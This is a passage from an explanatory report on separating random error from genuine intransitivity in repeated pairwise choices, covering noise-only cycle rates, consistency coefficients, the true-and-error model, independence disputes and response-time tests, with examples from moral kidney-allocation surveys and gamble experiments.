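Looking at the hard items one at a time avoids this problem. In Study Two, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer:

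| Item | Usual answer, mean (median) seconds | Departure, mean (median) seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard item 1 | 10.0 (6) | 11.4 (8) |
| Hard item 2 | 9.1 (6) | 13.7 (8) |
| Hard item 3 | 9.1 (6) | 12.4 (8) |

This fits close calls, where people hesitate before choosing, and is the opposite of what haste would produce. But part of the gap may come from differences between people. Those who waver contribute most of the departures, so if they are also slow readers, departures will look slow even if each person spends the same time on both kinds of answer. In Study Two, people who took longer on an item were slightly less stable on it (a correlation of −0.16), while Study One showed no clear relationship. Comparing response times for departures and usual answers within each person would show whether differences between people explain the gap.

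Keswani and colleagues also found that stability was lower when response times were longer. They rescaled each person's times so that the fastest answer was 0 and the slowest was 1. An increase in average time from 0 to 1 was associated with a drop in stability of about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for the item's difficulty and the number of features the person seemed to use. Real differences in average time are much smaller, so the effect is modest.

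Haste may still matter for some people. Among participants with less stable answers, those whose session models were also less stable answered faster than those with stable models. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the faster group deliberated less. This is hard to judge because response times were rescaled for each person, so one long pause makes all of that person's other answers look quick.

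### Why a single speed cutoff removes the wrong answers

A careful respondent who sees at a glance that one patient is better on seven of eight features may answer in three seconds, while another who is watching television and clicking at random may take 12 seconds per item. A four-second cutoff would discard the careful answer and keep the random ones. In Study Two, the median time on the repeated items was six seconds, so a six-second cutoff could discard up to half of those answers, many of them good.

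Removing slow answers causes a different problem, which is that it makes people look a little more stable. Boerstler and colleagues removed answers more than three standard deviations from the mean time, and Keswani and colleagues used two. In Study Two, the remaining times had a mean of 8.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 8.8. Three standard deviations below that mean is less than zero, so the rule could remove only slow answers. Some of those must have come from people who had walked away from the screen, but others were probably close calls. Answers that differ from a person's usual choice tend to be slow, so they are more likely to be removed.

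Researchers could set a minimum response time by measuring accuracy at each speed on items with an obvious answer. If people who answer in under two seconds get these items right only half the time, answers that fast are no better than guesses. If people who take three seconds are right 98% of the time, three seconds is enough to read an easy item. It may not be enough for an item whose features conflict, so those items would need a higher minimum. This method takes many more than two checks per person, but researchers can pool answers across the whole sample.

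Even a well-chosen cutoff would miss a respondent who was watching television. It also wouldn't show which slow answers were mistakes, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times differently, to identify preference cycles that noise can't explain. For estimating noise, slow answers should stay in the data unless the person had clearly stopped taking the survey, because hesitation over a close choice is one of the main sources of the reversals researchers are trying to count.

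## How many cycles noise alone produces

Someone with a perfectly consistent ranking will still sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because a single wrong answer can turn a ranking into a cycle. The noise-only cycle rate is the share of triads that errors alone would turn into cycles. If the person errs on 14% of answers, as people do on the hardest kidney items in Study Two, and every pair is equally hard, the rate is about 12%. It drops to about 5% if the best and worst of the three options are easier to tell apart than the other pairs, and to about 1% if every pair is easy.

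### From errors to cycles

Suppose a respondent ranks three patients A, B, C, from most to least deserving, and errs on each pair independently of the others. The three answers can come out in eight ways:

| Pairs answered wrongly | Ranking that fits the answers | Probability if every error rate is 14% |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 63.6% |
| A–B | B, A, C | 10.4% |
| B–C | A, C, B | 10.4% |
| A–C | None (cycle) | 10.4% |
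| A–B and B–C | None (cycle) | 1.7% |
| A–B and A–C | B, C, A | 1.7% |
| B–C and A–C | C, A, B | 1.7% |
| All three | C, B, A | 0.3% |

So noise can produce a cycle in two ways. The respondent may get both neighbouring pairs right but pick C over A, or get both neighbouring pairs wrong and pick A over C. Writing e_AB for the error rate on A and B, and so on, the noise-only cycle rate is:

P(cycle) = (1 − e_AB)(1 − e_BC)e_AC + e_AB × e_BC × (1 − e_AC)

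Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, use a longer version with a term for every pattern of preferences a person might have, including cyclic ones. If the three error rates are equal, the short version simplifies:

P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

The noise-only cycle rate is exactly half the reversal rate, 2e(1 − e), so a researcher can halve the reversal rate without working out the error rate. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, notes that an 18% reversal rate implies a 10% error rate. The noise-only cycle rate is then 9%. Reversal rates of 17–20%, as on the hard kidney items in Study Two, imply that noise alone would turn about 9–10% of equally hard triads into cycles.

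The formula also gives the right answer for someone who answers by flipping a coin. With an error rate of 50%, all eight patterns are equally likely and two of them are cycles, so the expected cycle rate is 25%.

A survey with few cycles can still contain many errors, because most errors do not create a cycle. At a 14% error rate, 36% of triads contain at least one wrong answer, but two thirds of those triads still fit a ranking that differs from the respondent's own.

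The table also shows that one cycle appears six times as often as its opposite. Birnbaum credits Sopher and Gigliotti's *Intransitive cycles* (1993) with pointing out that errors can easily produce this kind of imbalance, which some researchers used to treat as evidence of real intransitivity.

### Why the spacing of the options matters

The error rate when comparing the best and worst options matters most, because a single error there always creates a cycle. That pair is often the easiest to judge.

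| Triad | Error rate on neighbouring pairs | Error rate on the widest pair | Noise-only cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs hard | 14% | 14% | 12.0% |
| Only neighbouring pairs hard | 14% | 4% | 4.8% |
| All pairs easy | 1% | 1% | 1.0% |

When only the neighbouring pairs are hard, an error on the widest pair alone accounts for 3.0 of the 4.8 percentage points (0.86² × 0.04), and errors on both neighbouring pairs but not the widest account for 1.9 (0.14² × 0.96).

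The 4% is an illustration, but the Bradley-Terry model gives a similar figure. An error rate of 14% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.8. If that gap separates A from B and B from C, then A and C are about 3.6 apart. The model then predicts a 2.6% error rate on A and C, and cycles in 3.8% of triads. Under this model, nobody with a clear ranking could err 14% of the time on all three pairs. The 12% figure assumes someone errs equally often however far apart the options are.

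The widest pair isn't always the easiest, though. Birnbaum describes a traveller who is indifferent between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris. The traveller always takes Rome plus one dollar over Rome alone, but picks at random between Rome plus one dollar and Paris. A cycle occurs when the traveller picks Rome over Paris and Paris over Rome plus one dollar. This happens 25% of the time, as often as for someone who flips a coin on all three pairs, even though the traveller never makes a mistake on the one pair with a clear answer. A moral survey could create the same situation with two patients who differ only by one drink a week and a third who differs from both in many ways.

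Error rates do vary this much between questions. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated them for 33 choices between gambles, which 100 people had each made twice. The estimates ranged from 0 to 41%. For one set of three gambles, they were 5% for X against Y, 6% for Y against Z and 24% for X against Z. An estimated 81% of people ranked these gambles Y, X, Z, and 17% X, Y, Z.

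If everyone erred at those rates, as the model assumes, noise would produce cycles in 5% of triads from people with the ranking Y, X, Z, whose widest pair, Y and Z, has an error rate of 6%. The cycle rate would be 22% among people with the ranking X, Y, Z, because their widest pair, X and Z, is also the hardest question. Using the average of the three error rates would give a cycle rate of 10%, which is wrong for both groups.

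Spacing also matters for a prediction in Hanson's *Intransitivity Is Invisible*. Hanson imagines asking random people to compare random options, such as charities, foods or films, and to estimate how likely each answer is to be mistaken. Hanson expects that mostly transitive preferences plus those error rates, corrected for overconfidence, would produce about as much intransitivity as people show. But random options are often far apart, so noise should produce few cycles among them and many more among moral violations chosen to be equally severe. A number of cycles that noise alone could explain in a survey of such violations could therefore be mostly real in a survey of random options.

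### Seven options, 35 triads

A survey of seven options has 35 triads. Some triads share pairs, so their cycles are not independent, but the expected number of cycles is still 35 times the average cycle rate.

| Respondent | Expected cycles | Chance of no cycles at all |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ranking, errs on 1% of every pair | 0.35 | 86% |
| Has a ranking, errs on 14% of every pair | 4.2 | 12% |
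| Flips a coin | 8.75 | 0.24% |

If every triad had the 4.8% cycle rate from the example with hard neighbouring pairs, the expected number of cycles would be 1.7. No real set of seven options could quite match that example, because the widest pair in one triad is a narrower pair in another. More realistically, if the seven options are evenly spaced and a Bradley-Terry respondent errs 14% of the time on each pair of neighbours, the expected number is only about 0.3, because most triads include at least one very easy pair. A 14% error rate on neighbouring options can therefore produce four cycles or almost none, depending on how the options are spaced.

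A respondent who answers by coin flip has a 0.24% chance of avoiding a cycle, because 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible answer sheets match a ranking.

Checking for any cycle at all is a poor test of whether a person has a ranking. Someone with a perfect ranking and a 14% error rate on every pair would fail it 88% of the time. Even with a 1% error rate, they would fail about one time in seven. When they failed at that lower rate, their answers would contain two or three cycles on average, because one wrong answer about two options far apart in the ranking creates several cycles at once.

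A single answer sheet may not distinguish a noisy ranking from random clicking. Mathematicians call a complete set of pairwise results a tournament. Harris and McShane (2024), in *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads*, derive formulas for how many tournaments contain each number of cycles from 0 to 14. With seven options, 75,600 answer sheets have exactly four cycles, according to *Number of n-node tournaments that have exactly four circular triads*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Adding the sheets with fewer cycles brings the total to 144,480. Random clicking would therefore produce four or fewer cycles about 7% of the time, and someone with a real ranking and a 14% error rate throughout would be expected to produce about four.

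### The coefficient of consistence

In 1940 the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith proposed what became the standard summary of a respondent's cycles, the coefficient of consistence. *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, the documentation for a statistics program, defines it as:

coefficient = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of cycles, and T_max is the largest possible number. For n options, T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even, so seven options can produce at most 14 cycles. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a sheet with T_max cycles.

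With seven options, random answers produce an average of 8.75 cycles and an average coefficient of 0.38 rather than zero. The average coefficient is 0.75 with three options and 0.14 with twenty, so coefficients from surveys with different numbers of options are not comparable.

The documentation includes an example from Kendall and Babington Smith, in which a dog chose between six foods in pairs. The dog preferred meat to chocolate and chocolate to apple, but apple to meat. Its choices contained five cycles out of a possible eight, which gives a coefficient of 0.38. The documentation calls this moderate consistency, but a dog choosing at random would also produce five cycles on average.

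The coefficient leaves out the respondent's error rate, the spacing of the options, and whether a cycle would come back if the questions were repeated. It doesn't even count errors reliably:

| Answers on seven options | Cycles | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One error, on the top and bottom options | 5 | 0.64 |
| Three errors, swapping 1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th, and 5th with 6th | 0 | 1.00 |
| No errors, but a real cycle among three neighbouring options | 1 | 0.93 |

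Someone with a genuinely cyclic preference can thus score much higher than someone with a perfect ranking who misread one question.

Kendall also proposed a test of whether a respondent has fewer cycles than random choice would produce. Passing it shows only that the answers were not random, and failing it isn't conclusive either. In Wasson and colleagues' study, averaging Llama 4's choice probabilities over all the vignette sets and both presentation orders left 11 cycles among the seven moral principles, for a coefficient of 0.21. Coin-flipping would produce fewer cycles on average, but it would produce 11 or more about a quarter of the time.

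### Errors that persist

Halving the reversal rate to estimate the error rate works only if a person's errors are independent between showings. Someone who misunderstands an item may give the same wrong answer both times. That error isn't counted as a reversal, but it can still create a cycle.

Suppose that 7% of a person's answers are wrong for the whole session and that the person also makes momentary errors 7% of the time. The person would reverse their answers on 13% of repeated items, which implies cycles on 6.5% of equally hard triads. But the combined error rate is about 13%, so noise would actually produce cycles on 11% of those triads. A researcher using the reversal rate would underestimate the noise and could mistake the extra cycles for real intransitivity.

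Repeating the items on different days might reveal such errors, but it also counts changes of mind as noise, so it can overestimate how many cycles noise produces in a single sitting. The kidney figures may have this problem because they mostly compare answers from different days.

Preferences may shift even within an afternoon. In Birnbaum's 2021 experiment, students chose between gambles in 30 short sessions, all within two hours, and saw each choice twice per session. For 21 of the 22 students analysed, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart. Within a session, the median student gave matching answers 90% of the time. A 10% reversal rate would imply cycles on about 5% of triads if all the pairs were equally hard.

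In *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison* (Peterson and Brown, 1998), students chose between public goods, private goods and sums of money. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, reanalysed the 155 choices that each of 327 students made. The researchers had ranked each student's options by how often the student chose them, and flagged the answers that went against this ranking. They then repeated, without warning, the questions behind all the flagged answers and ten others per student. Students switched 61% of the flagged answers and 9% of the others.

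This is roughly what noise would produce. In simulations, about 72% of flagged answers were real errors. If students erred 9% of the time on every question, they would switch about 68% of flagged answers on the retest. A higher error rate on close calls could explain much of the shortfall.

However, students switched flagged answers less often when the two options were far apart in their ranking. Kingsley expected the opposite, because a slip that contradicts a strong preference should nearly always disappear on a retest. Some of the flagged answers may have been lasting misunderstandings or real preferences that the ranking did not reflect.

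The timing of a retest matters too. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, found that people became more consistent over a long series of pairwise choices. An error rate measured at the end would therefore predict too few cycles among the early answers.

### Errors that are linked across pairs

A respondent who briefly overrates patient A may favour A over both B and C. Both errors come from the same impression, which tends to prevent cycles. If the respondent judged all three pairs from one fixed impression of each patient, the answers would always fit a ranking.

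Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, calculate how often cycles occur when people partly remember their impressions. Their decision maker compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A, remembering the impression of B for the second comparison and of C for the third. By the third comparison, the decision maker has forgotten the first impression of A and forms a new one. A cycle occurs only if the four impressions rank in the order A, B, C, new A, or the reverse. If the three options are equally good on average, all 24 possible orders are equally likely, so a cycle occurs in 2 of 24 cases, or about 8%.

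Each of those choices is still a coin toss on its own. If the researcher repeated a pair after the decision maker had forgotten both options, the reversal rate would be 50%. Halving that would give a predicted cycle rate of 25% of triads, three times the actual rate. Shuffling the questions should weaken this kind of memory, because the three pairs in a triad would rarely appear in a row.

Correlated errors can also create cycles. Suppose a survey shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. A respondent who always clicks the option on the left will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This cycle will look like a stable preference unless the researcher swaps the sides on the second showing.

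Finally, the respondent may have no single ranking. The adviser in the first section, who ranked three meeting places differently on each of three days, picks the more popular place in each pair two times in three. If each question came on a randomly chosen day, the reversal rate would be 44%, and halving it would predict cycles on 22% of triads. The true rate is 33%, which Rubinstein and Segal prove is the maximum for someone who draws a new ranking for every choice. They also warn that a low number of cycles doesn't prove that someone has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes, since people who rely on fresh impressions often produce few cycles too.

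### People with different error rates

If, as before, half of a sample never errs and the other half errs 28% of the time on every pair, the average error rate is 14%, which would imply cycles on 12% of triads. But the careful half produces no cycles and the noisy half produces them on 20% of triads, so the true average is 10%. Using the average error rate therefore overestimates how many cycles noise produces. Halving the average reversal rate, which is 20% in this sample, gives the correct 10%.

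The bias can reverse if the widest pair is easier than the neighbouring pairs. Suppose the noisy half of the sample errs 28% of the time on neighbouring pairs and 8% on the widest one. The sample averages are 14% and 4%, which give the 4.8% cycle rate from the earlier example, but the true cycle rate is 5.7%. Many cycles now come from errors on both neighbouring pairs, and these double errors are concentrated among the noisy people.

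Researchers can avoid both biases by calculating a separate cycle rate for each person from that person's own repeated answers. This takes many questions. Seven options make 21 pairs, so showing each pair ten times requires 210 questions.

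## Methods for separating error from true intransitivity

No test detects every true cycle without also misclassifying some people who have a ranking. Tests based only on how often a person chose each option can misclassify a consistent person who makes errors as intransitive, and someone who often chooses in a cycle as transitive. The true-and-error model avoids several of these mistakes by using whole patterns of answers, and response times provide a different kind of evidence. Most of these methods need more repeated questions than a moral survey has room for.

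### One ranking, followed most of the time

Write P(xy) for the probability that a person chooses x over y. Under the weak utility model, the person has one ranking and follows it on every pair at least half the time. If the ranking is x, y, z, the model requires:

P(xy) ≥ 0.5, P(yz) ≥ 0.5, P(xz) ≥ 0.5

The model fits someone who makes these three choices 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, but it does not fit the respondent with the five-year rule, because every ranking of the three patients contradicts at least one choice they always make.

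The high-certainty model raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Wasson and colleagues tested language models against both versions, and *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* applied similar models to the moral choices of 28 people.

The high-certainty model tests whether a person gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, as well as whether their preferences are transitive, so failing it is not evidence of a cycle. Close calls make people less consistent. On the hard kidney items in Study Two, people gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time on average, so a typical participant would fail on those items alone.

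Failing the weak utility model doesn't prove true intransitivity either. The dissertation adviser who ranks three meeting places differently on different days fails it despite having a ranking every day. Regenwetter and colleagues also object that the model doesn't distinguish between choosing x over y 50.0001% of the time and always choosing it. They find it unsatisfying to explain choice rates near 50% as a fixed preference with an error rate of almost one half.

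Researchers also have to allow for chance, because they observe proportions rather than the underlying probabilities. Suppose a person follows a ranking 60% of the time on each of three pairs and sees each pair 21 times. On any one pair, most of the answers have a 17% chance of going against the ranking, so the three majorities form a cycle about 14% of the time. For someone with no leaning on any pair, the chance of a cycle is 25%, and more repetitions won't lower it. A proper test checks whether probabilities that fit the model could plausibly have produced the observed proportions.

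### A mixture of rankings

In the random utility model, the person draws a new ranking for each choice, and P(xy) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y.

This limits which probabilities can occur together. Suppose a person chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. At most 20% of the rankings drawn can break one of those two orderings. The other 80% or more place x above y and y above z, so they also place x above z. The general rule is the triangle inequality:

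P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

The inequality must hold however the three options are labelled. The adviser with three buildings just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast this with another adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 70%. This adviser looks more consistent, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit, so no mixture of rankings could produce these choices.

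Neither the weak utility model nor the random utility model implies the other. Wasson and colleagues show this with two examples, which appear in the second and third rows here:

| P(xy), P(yz), P(xz) | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail (1.5) |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Fail | Fail | Pass (0.8) |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 (the other adviser) | Pass | Fail | Fail (1.1) |
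| 1, 1, 0 (the five-year rule) | Fail | Fail | Fail (2) |

With up to five options, choice probabilities fit the random utility model if and only if they satisfy the triangle inequalities. With seven, they can satisfy all of these inequalities and still not fit the model, so researchers have to check whether the 21 choice probabilities are a weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings.

The random utility model's weak point is that it doesn't allow for mistakes. Birnbaum shows that the 90%, 90% and 70% choices could come from someone who always ranks the options in the same order but answers wrongly 10%, 10% and 30% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues' claim that only the second adviser's rationality is in question holds only if advisers never make mistakes.

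A person with one ranking violates the triangle inequality if their error rate in choosing between the best and worst options exceeds their other two error rates combined. This should be uncommon, but it happened in the previous section's gamble study, where people with the ranking X, Y, Z had error rates of 24% on that pair and 5% and 6% on the others. Someone with error rates of 10% on that pair and 1% on each of the others would violate the triangle inequality but still satisfy the high-certainty model.

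### Unequal error rates

In many older studies, participants answered each question once, and researchers looked for more cycles in one direction than the other. Regret theory, which holds that people choose partly to avoid regret over giving up the other option, predicts this imbalance.

As the previous section mentioned, Sopher and Gigliotti pointed out that errors can produce it too. The imbalance can be large if some pairs have higher error rates than others. Suppose half of a sample ranks three options X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Y, X, Z. Nobody has a cyclic preference. The share of people who nevertheless answer in a circle depends on the error rates:

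| Error rates on X–Y, Y–Z and X–Z | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | The opposite cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5%, 6%, 24% | 11.3% | 2.3% |

When error rates are unequal, one cycle is about five times as common as its opposite. Most of the difference comes from people who rank the options X, Y, Z but often mistakenly choose Z over X, even though these two are the furthest apart in their ranking.

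Sopher and Gigliotti then fitted a model in which everyone was transitive and the error rates could differ. It explained the data, but *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* points out that some of the estimated error rates exceeded 25%. Birnbaum (2013) notes in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* that the model also had more unknowns than the data could determine. When each question appears only once, only the model's assumptions determine how much of the apparent intransitivity to attribute to error.

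### The true-and-error model

Repeating questions within a session lets researchers estimate error rates without assuming that anyone is transitive. The true-and-error model assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a session, so anyone who answers the same item differently must have made at least one error. The expected reversal rate is 2e(1 − e), where e is the item's error rate, so researchers can estimate e from the observed reversals.

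One example comes from Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. In an experiment, 327 people chose twice between a safer and a riskier gamble. The safer gamble was the choice of 181 people both times and the riskier one of 75 people both times, while 71 switched. Switching by 22% of people implies an error rate of 12%. If p is the share who truly prefer the safer gamble, then:

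P(safer both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

Solving this gives a p of 72%, although only 66% of the answers favoured the safer gamble. The estimate is higher because the model corrects for errors, which pull the observed share towards 50%.

For a triad, each person answers all three pairs twice. There are eight possible true patterns, six of them rankings and two of them cycles. The chance of giving a particular set of three answers on both passes is:

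P(same three answers twice) = sum over true patterns of (share of people with that pattern) × m₁² × m₂² × m₃²

Each m is 1 − e if the answer matches the true pattern on that item, and e if it doesn't.

This separates true cycles from accidental ones because an accidental cycle rarely comes back. With a 10% error rate on every item, someone with a ranking answers in a circle 9% of the time, but gives the same circle on both passes only 0.7% of the time. Someone with a cyclic preference does so 53% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 people, the expected results would be:

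| | Everyone has a ranking | 5% have a cyclic preference |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate on each item | 18% | 18% |
| People with a cycle on the first pass | 90 | 122 |
| People with the same cycle on both passes | 7 | 33 |

A researcher with data from only the first pass could explain the 122 cycles by assuming an error rate of 14% instead of 10%. With data from both passes, the researcher can calculate the error rate from the reversals. That rate is 10%, which would produce far fewer repeated cycles than were observed.

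In practice, researchers estimate all the model's parameters at once. Two passes through a triad allow 64 combinations of answers, and the model has only ten free parameters to fit their frequencies, so it is testable. If it fits, the researcher sets the shares of both cyclic patterns to zero and refits the model. A much worse fit is evidence of real cycles. In one of Birnbaum's invented datasets, the misfit statistic rose from 11.5 to 108.3.

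The model's results depend on what it counts as error. It treats a misunderstanding that lasts the whole session as a true preference. In the previous section's example of such errors, about 6.5% of equally hard triads would look truly cyclic, even though the person had a ranking.

The simplest version also gives everyone the same error rate on an item, which isn't realistic. Birnbaum estimated error rates of 0–4% for the 183 of 327 people who reversed at most one of ten choices, and 9–32% for the other 144. Sorting people by their reversals exaggerates the gap, but another analysis of the experiment also favoured a model in which people differ in noise.

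The resulting bias may be modest. If everyone in a sample has a ranking, but half never err and the other half err 28% of the time, a model with one error rate for everybody would predict that 0.8% of people repeat a cycle, when 1.2% actually would. The model would fit the excess by classifying just under 1% of people as truly cyclic. This bias matters if the estimated share of truly cyclic people is 1% or 2%, but not if it is 20%.

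### Are repeated choices independent?

Regenwetter and colleagues and Birnbaum agree that people's preferences can vary, but disagree about how one person's repeated answers are related. In their statistical tests, Regenwetter and colleagues assume that each answer is independent of earlier ones and that the probability of each answer stays the same throughout the study. Birnbaum assumes only that the errors are independent, and allows true preferences to last for a whole session and then change.

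The case for treating answers as independent is largely practical. With five options, a researcher who assumes independence has to estimate only ten choice probabilities. Without that assumption, the researcher must estimate how often each of 1,024 possible answer patterns occurs, and *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* points out that around a thousand of them would never appear in a realistic experiment. Regenwetter and colleagues hoped that filler questions between the choices would make independence a reasonable assumption.

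Birnbaum objects that choice proportions can hide cycles. Suppose a respondent compares the three kidney patients from the first section in 20 sessions. In nine, the respondent uses the five-year rule and chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In the other eleven, the respondent goes only by years of life gained and ranks the patients Z, Y, X. The choice probabilities are:

P(XY) = 0.45, P(YZ) = 0.45, P(XZ) = 0

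These choice proportions fit the weak utility model, with the ranking Z, Y, X, and they satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.45 + 0.45 − 0 = 0.9, which is below the limit of 1. Yet the respondent's choices were cyclic in nine of the 20 sessions. In Birnbaum's more extreme example, a person follows one cycle 66% of the time and the opposite cycle 34% of the time, so every session is cyclic, but the triangle inequality still holds.

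Looking at whole sessions reveals both cases. The kidney respondent's choices on X–Y and Y–Z always change together, which would be very unlikely if the answers were independent. If each session included every question twice, the respondent would also give the same answer both times, showing that the cycles were not slips.

Evidence suggests that real answers aren't independent. Birnbaum compared the 20 rounds of choices that each participant made in Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment. For 15 of the 18 participants, choices differed more between rounds that were further apart, which shouldn't happen if the probabilities stay fixed. Birnbaum and Bahra also found people who answered 20 choices one way in one block of questions and reversed all 20 in another.

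Birnbaum's test on the 327 people is weaker evidence about individuals. If answers were independent, we would expect 146 people to switch between the two gambles, but only 71 did. This could happen because some people prefer safer gambles and others riskier ones, even if nobody's preferences change. The result does show that researchers shouldn't pool people's answers as if they came from one person.

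According to Birnbaum's 2013 article, Regenwetter and co-authors replied that analysing patterns requires more extensive data, and that they knew of no test of independence for samples as small as theirs. Birnbaum proposed two such tests. One checks whether reversals increase with the time between sessions, and the other checks whether some pairs of sessions differ much more than others.

In 2013, Cha, Regenwetter and others conceded that choice proportions give the wrong diagnosis in Birnbaum's invented examples. But they argued that true-and-error models also assume independent answers, and that a model that let true preferences change between sessions would be untestable. They also said the violations of independence didn't replicate.

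Birnbaum replied that the true-and-error model implies independent answers only when a person has the same true preferences throughout. If someone chooses A on both showings in each of the first eight sessions and B on both showings in each of the next twelve, 60% of the answers are B, so independence predicts that the two answers will differ in 48% of sessions. They never differ, and the true-and-error model fits perfectly with an error rate of zero. The model can still fail, for example if people switch from A to B within sessions much more often than from B to A.

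Birnbaum has the stronger argument about what choice proportions can show. Whether they satisfy the triangle inequality doesn't settle whether cycles are present. How often people actually alternate between a cycle and another pattern is a separate, empirical question. Regenwetter and colleagues' practical worry also remains, because seven options allow far too many answer patterns for any survey to estimate how often each occurs. Researchers who use the true-and-error model can keep the analysis manageable by analyzing one triad at a time.

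Applying the model to each person separately can show whose preferences are cyclic and how often, which neither choice proportions nor a group analysis can do. If a group analysis finds that 10% of preference patterns are cyclic, one person in ten may always have cyclic preferences, or everyone may have them a tenth of the time. In the 2021 experiment with 30 short sessions, Birnbaum collected 60 answers to each question from every person, enough to estimate each person's error rates and share of cyclic patterns. Fourteen of the 22 people analysed showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study, which is further evidence against independence. The estimates still assume that preferences stay constant within a session, which is more plausible for a session of a few minutes than for one that lasts an afternoon.

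### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues worry about lopsided noise. A person who usually leans slightly towards x but occasionally feels strongly that y is better could choose x 60% of the time even though their average leaning favours y. Choice proportions alone can't reveal this, but response times might, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, so the occasional choices of y would be quick.

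Their method compares how the two answers accumulate over time. It counts x as the preferred option if, for every time limit t:

P(xy) × F(xy)(t) ≥ P(yx) × F(yx)(t)

Here F(xy)(t) is the share of the person's x answers that came within t seconds. In other words, whatever deadline the researcher picks, the answers given before it must include at least as many choices of x as of y. For example, two respondents might each choose x on 12 of 20 showings:

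| Answers given within | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3 x, 1 y | 1 x, 4 y |
| 6 seconds | 7 x, 3 y | 5 x, 6 y |
| 10 seconds | 10 x, 6 y | 9 x, 8 y |
| Any time | 12 x, 8 y | 12 x, 8 y |

If x also leads at the deadlines in between, the method identifies x as the first respondent's preference. It supports no conclusion about the second respondent's preference, because that respondent's fastest answers mostly favoured y.

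If faster answers come from stronger momentary leanings and x leads at every deadline, then leanings at or above any given strength favour x at least as often as y. The average leaning must therefore also favour x. The method assumes that the noise averages to zero, so that the average leaning is the person's preference, but it does not require the noise to have any particular distribution.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count a cycle as real if the method identifies a preference for every pair in it. They applied this test to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people saw each of 20 pairs 12 times under each of four conditions. In the other, 30 people saw each of ten pairs 20 times while in a brain scanner.

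One person in the scanner study chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 55% of the time, the $475 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 80% of the time, and the $450 gamble over the $500 gamble 60% of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, but the timing confirmed only the first two preferences, so the cycle could be noise. Another person had majorities of 65%, 90% and 60% around a cycle of similar gambles, and the timing confirmed all three preferences.

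On average, the method confirmed 19% of a person's majority cycles in the larger experiment and 40% in the scanner study. The others may be real or accidental. A cruder check suggested much higher figures. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reasoned that cycles caused by noise should include at least one slow choice. But every choice was fast for that person in 54% of the majority cycles in the larger experiment and 90% in the scanner study.

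The most frequent cycles observed resemble the five-year rule. People accepted a series of small cuts in the prize, each for a small improvement in the odds, but rejected the combined trade, choosing the biggest prize over a large improvement in the odds.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can explain the confirmed cycles. This claim depends on strong preferences producing fast answers. If the adviser with three buildings answers faster when one meeting place is much closer, the less common answer in each pair will be the quicker one, and the method will correctly confirm no cycle. But if the adviser takes equally long over every choice, each majority answer will lead at every deadline, and the method will confirm a cycle for someone who had a ranking every day. Respondents to a moral survey who follow a simple rule might also answer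 at much the same speed however large the difference between the patients.

Chance can mislead researchers here too, because the mathematical result applies to a person's exact choice probabilities and timing distributions, and researchers have at most a few dozen answers per pair. If a researcher simply counts 20 answers from someone who chooses at random and takes equally long over both options, one option will lead or tie at every deadline 35% of the time. With 12 answers, the figure is 45%. When this happens on all three pairs of a triad, a quarter of the resulting sets of preferences will be cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the cycles they confirmed as a lower bound on true intransitivity, but some of them may have arisen by chance in this way.

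So far, the method has been used in favourable conditions, on gambles with one prize and one probability that people answered in about two seconds or less. Kidney items that list eight features are less favourable because much of the response time goes on reading. Still, when people departed from their usual answers on the hard items in Study Two, they tended to respond slowly, as expected under the method if those departures were errors.

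### How many repetitions each method needs

These are the numbers of showings that researchers have used, and what they would mean for a survey that compares seven moral violations in all 21 pairs:

| Method | Showings of each pair | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility, high certainty and random utility, for one person | 20 | 420 |
| True-and-error model, for a group | 2 | 42 |
| True-and-error model, for one person | 60 | 1,260 |
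| Response times | 12–20 | 252–420 |

Filler questions would add to these totals, and using as many as Tversky did would double them. At the pace of the larger kidney study, 420 questions would take around two and a half hours and 1,260 would take nearly eight hours, even without fillers.

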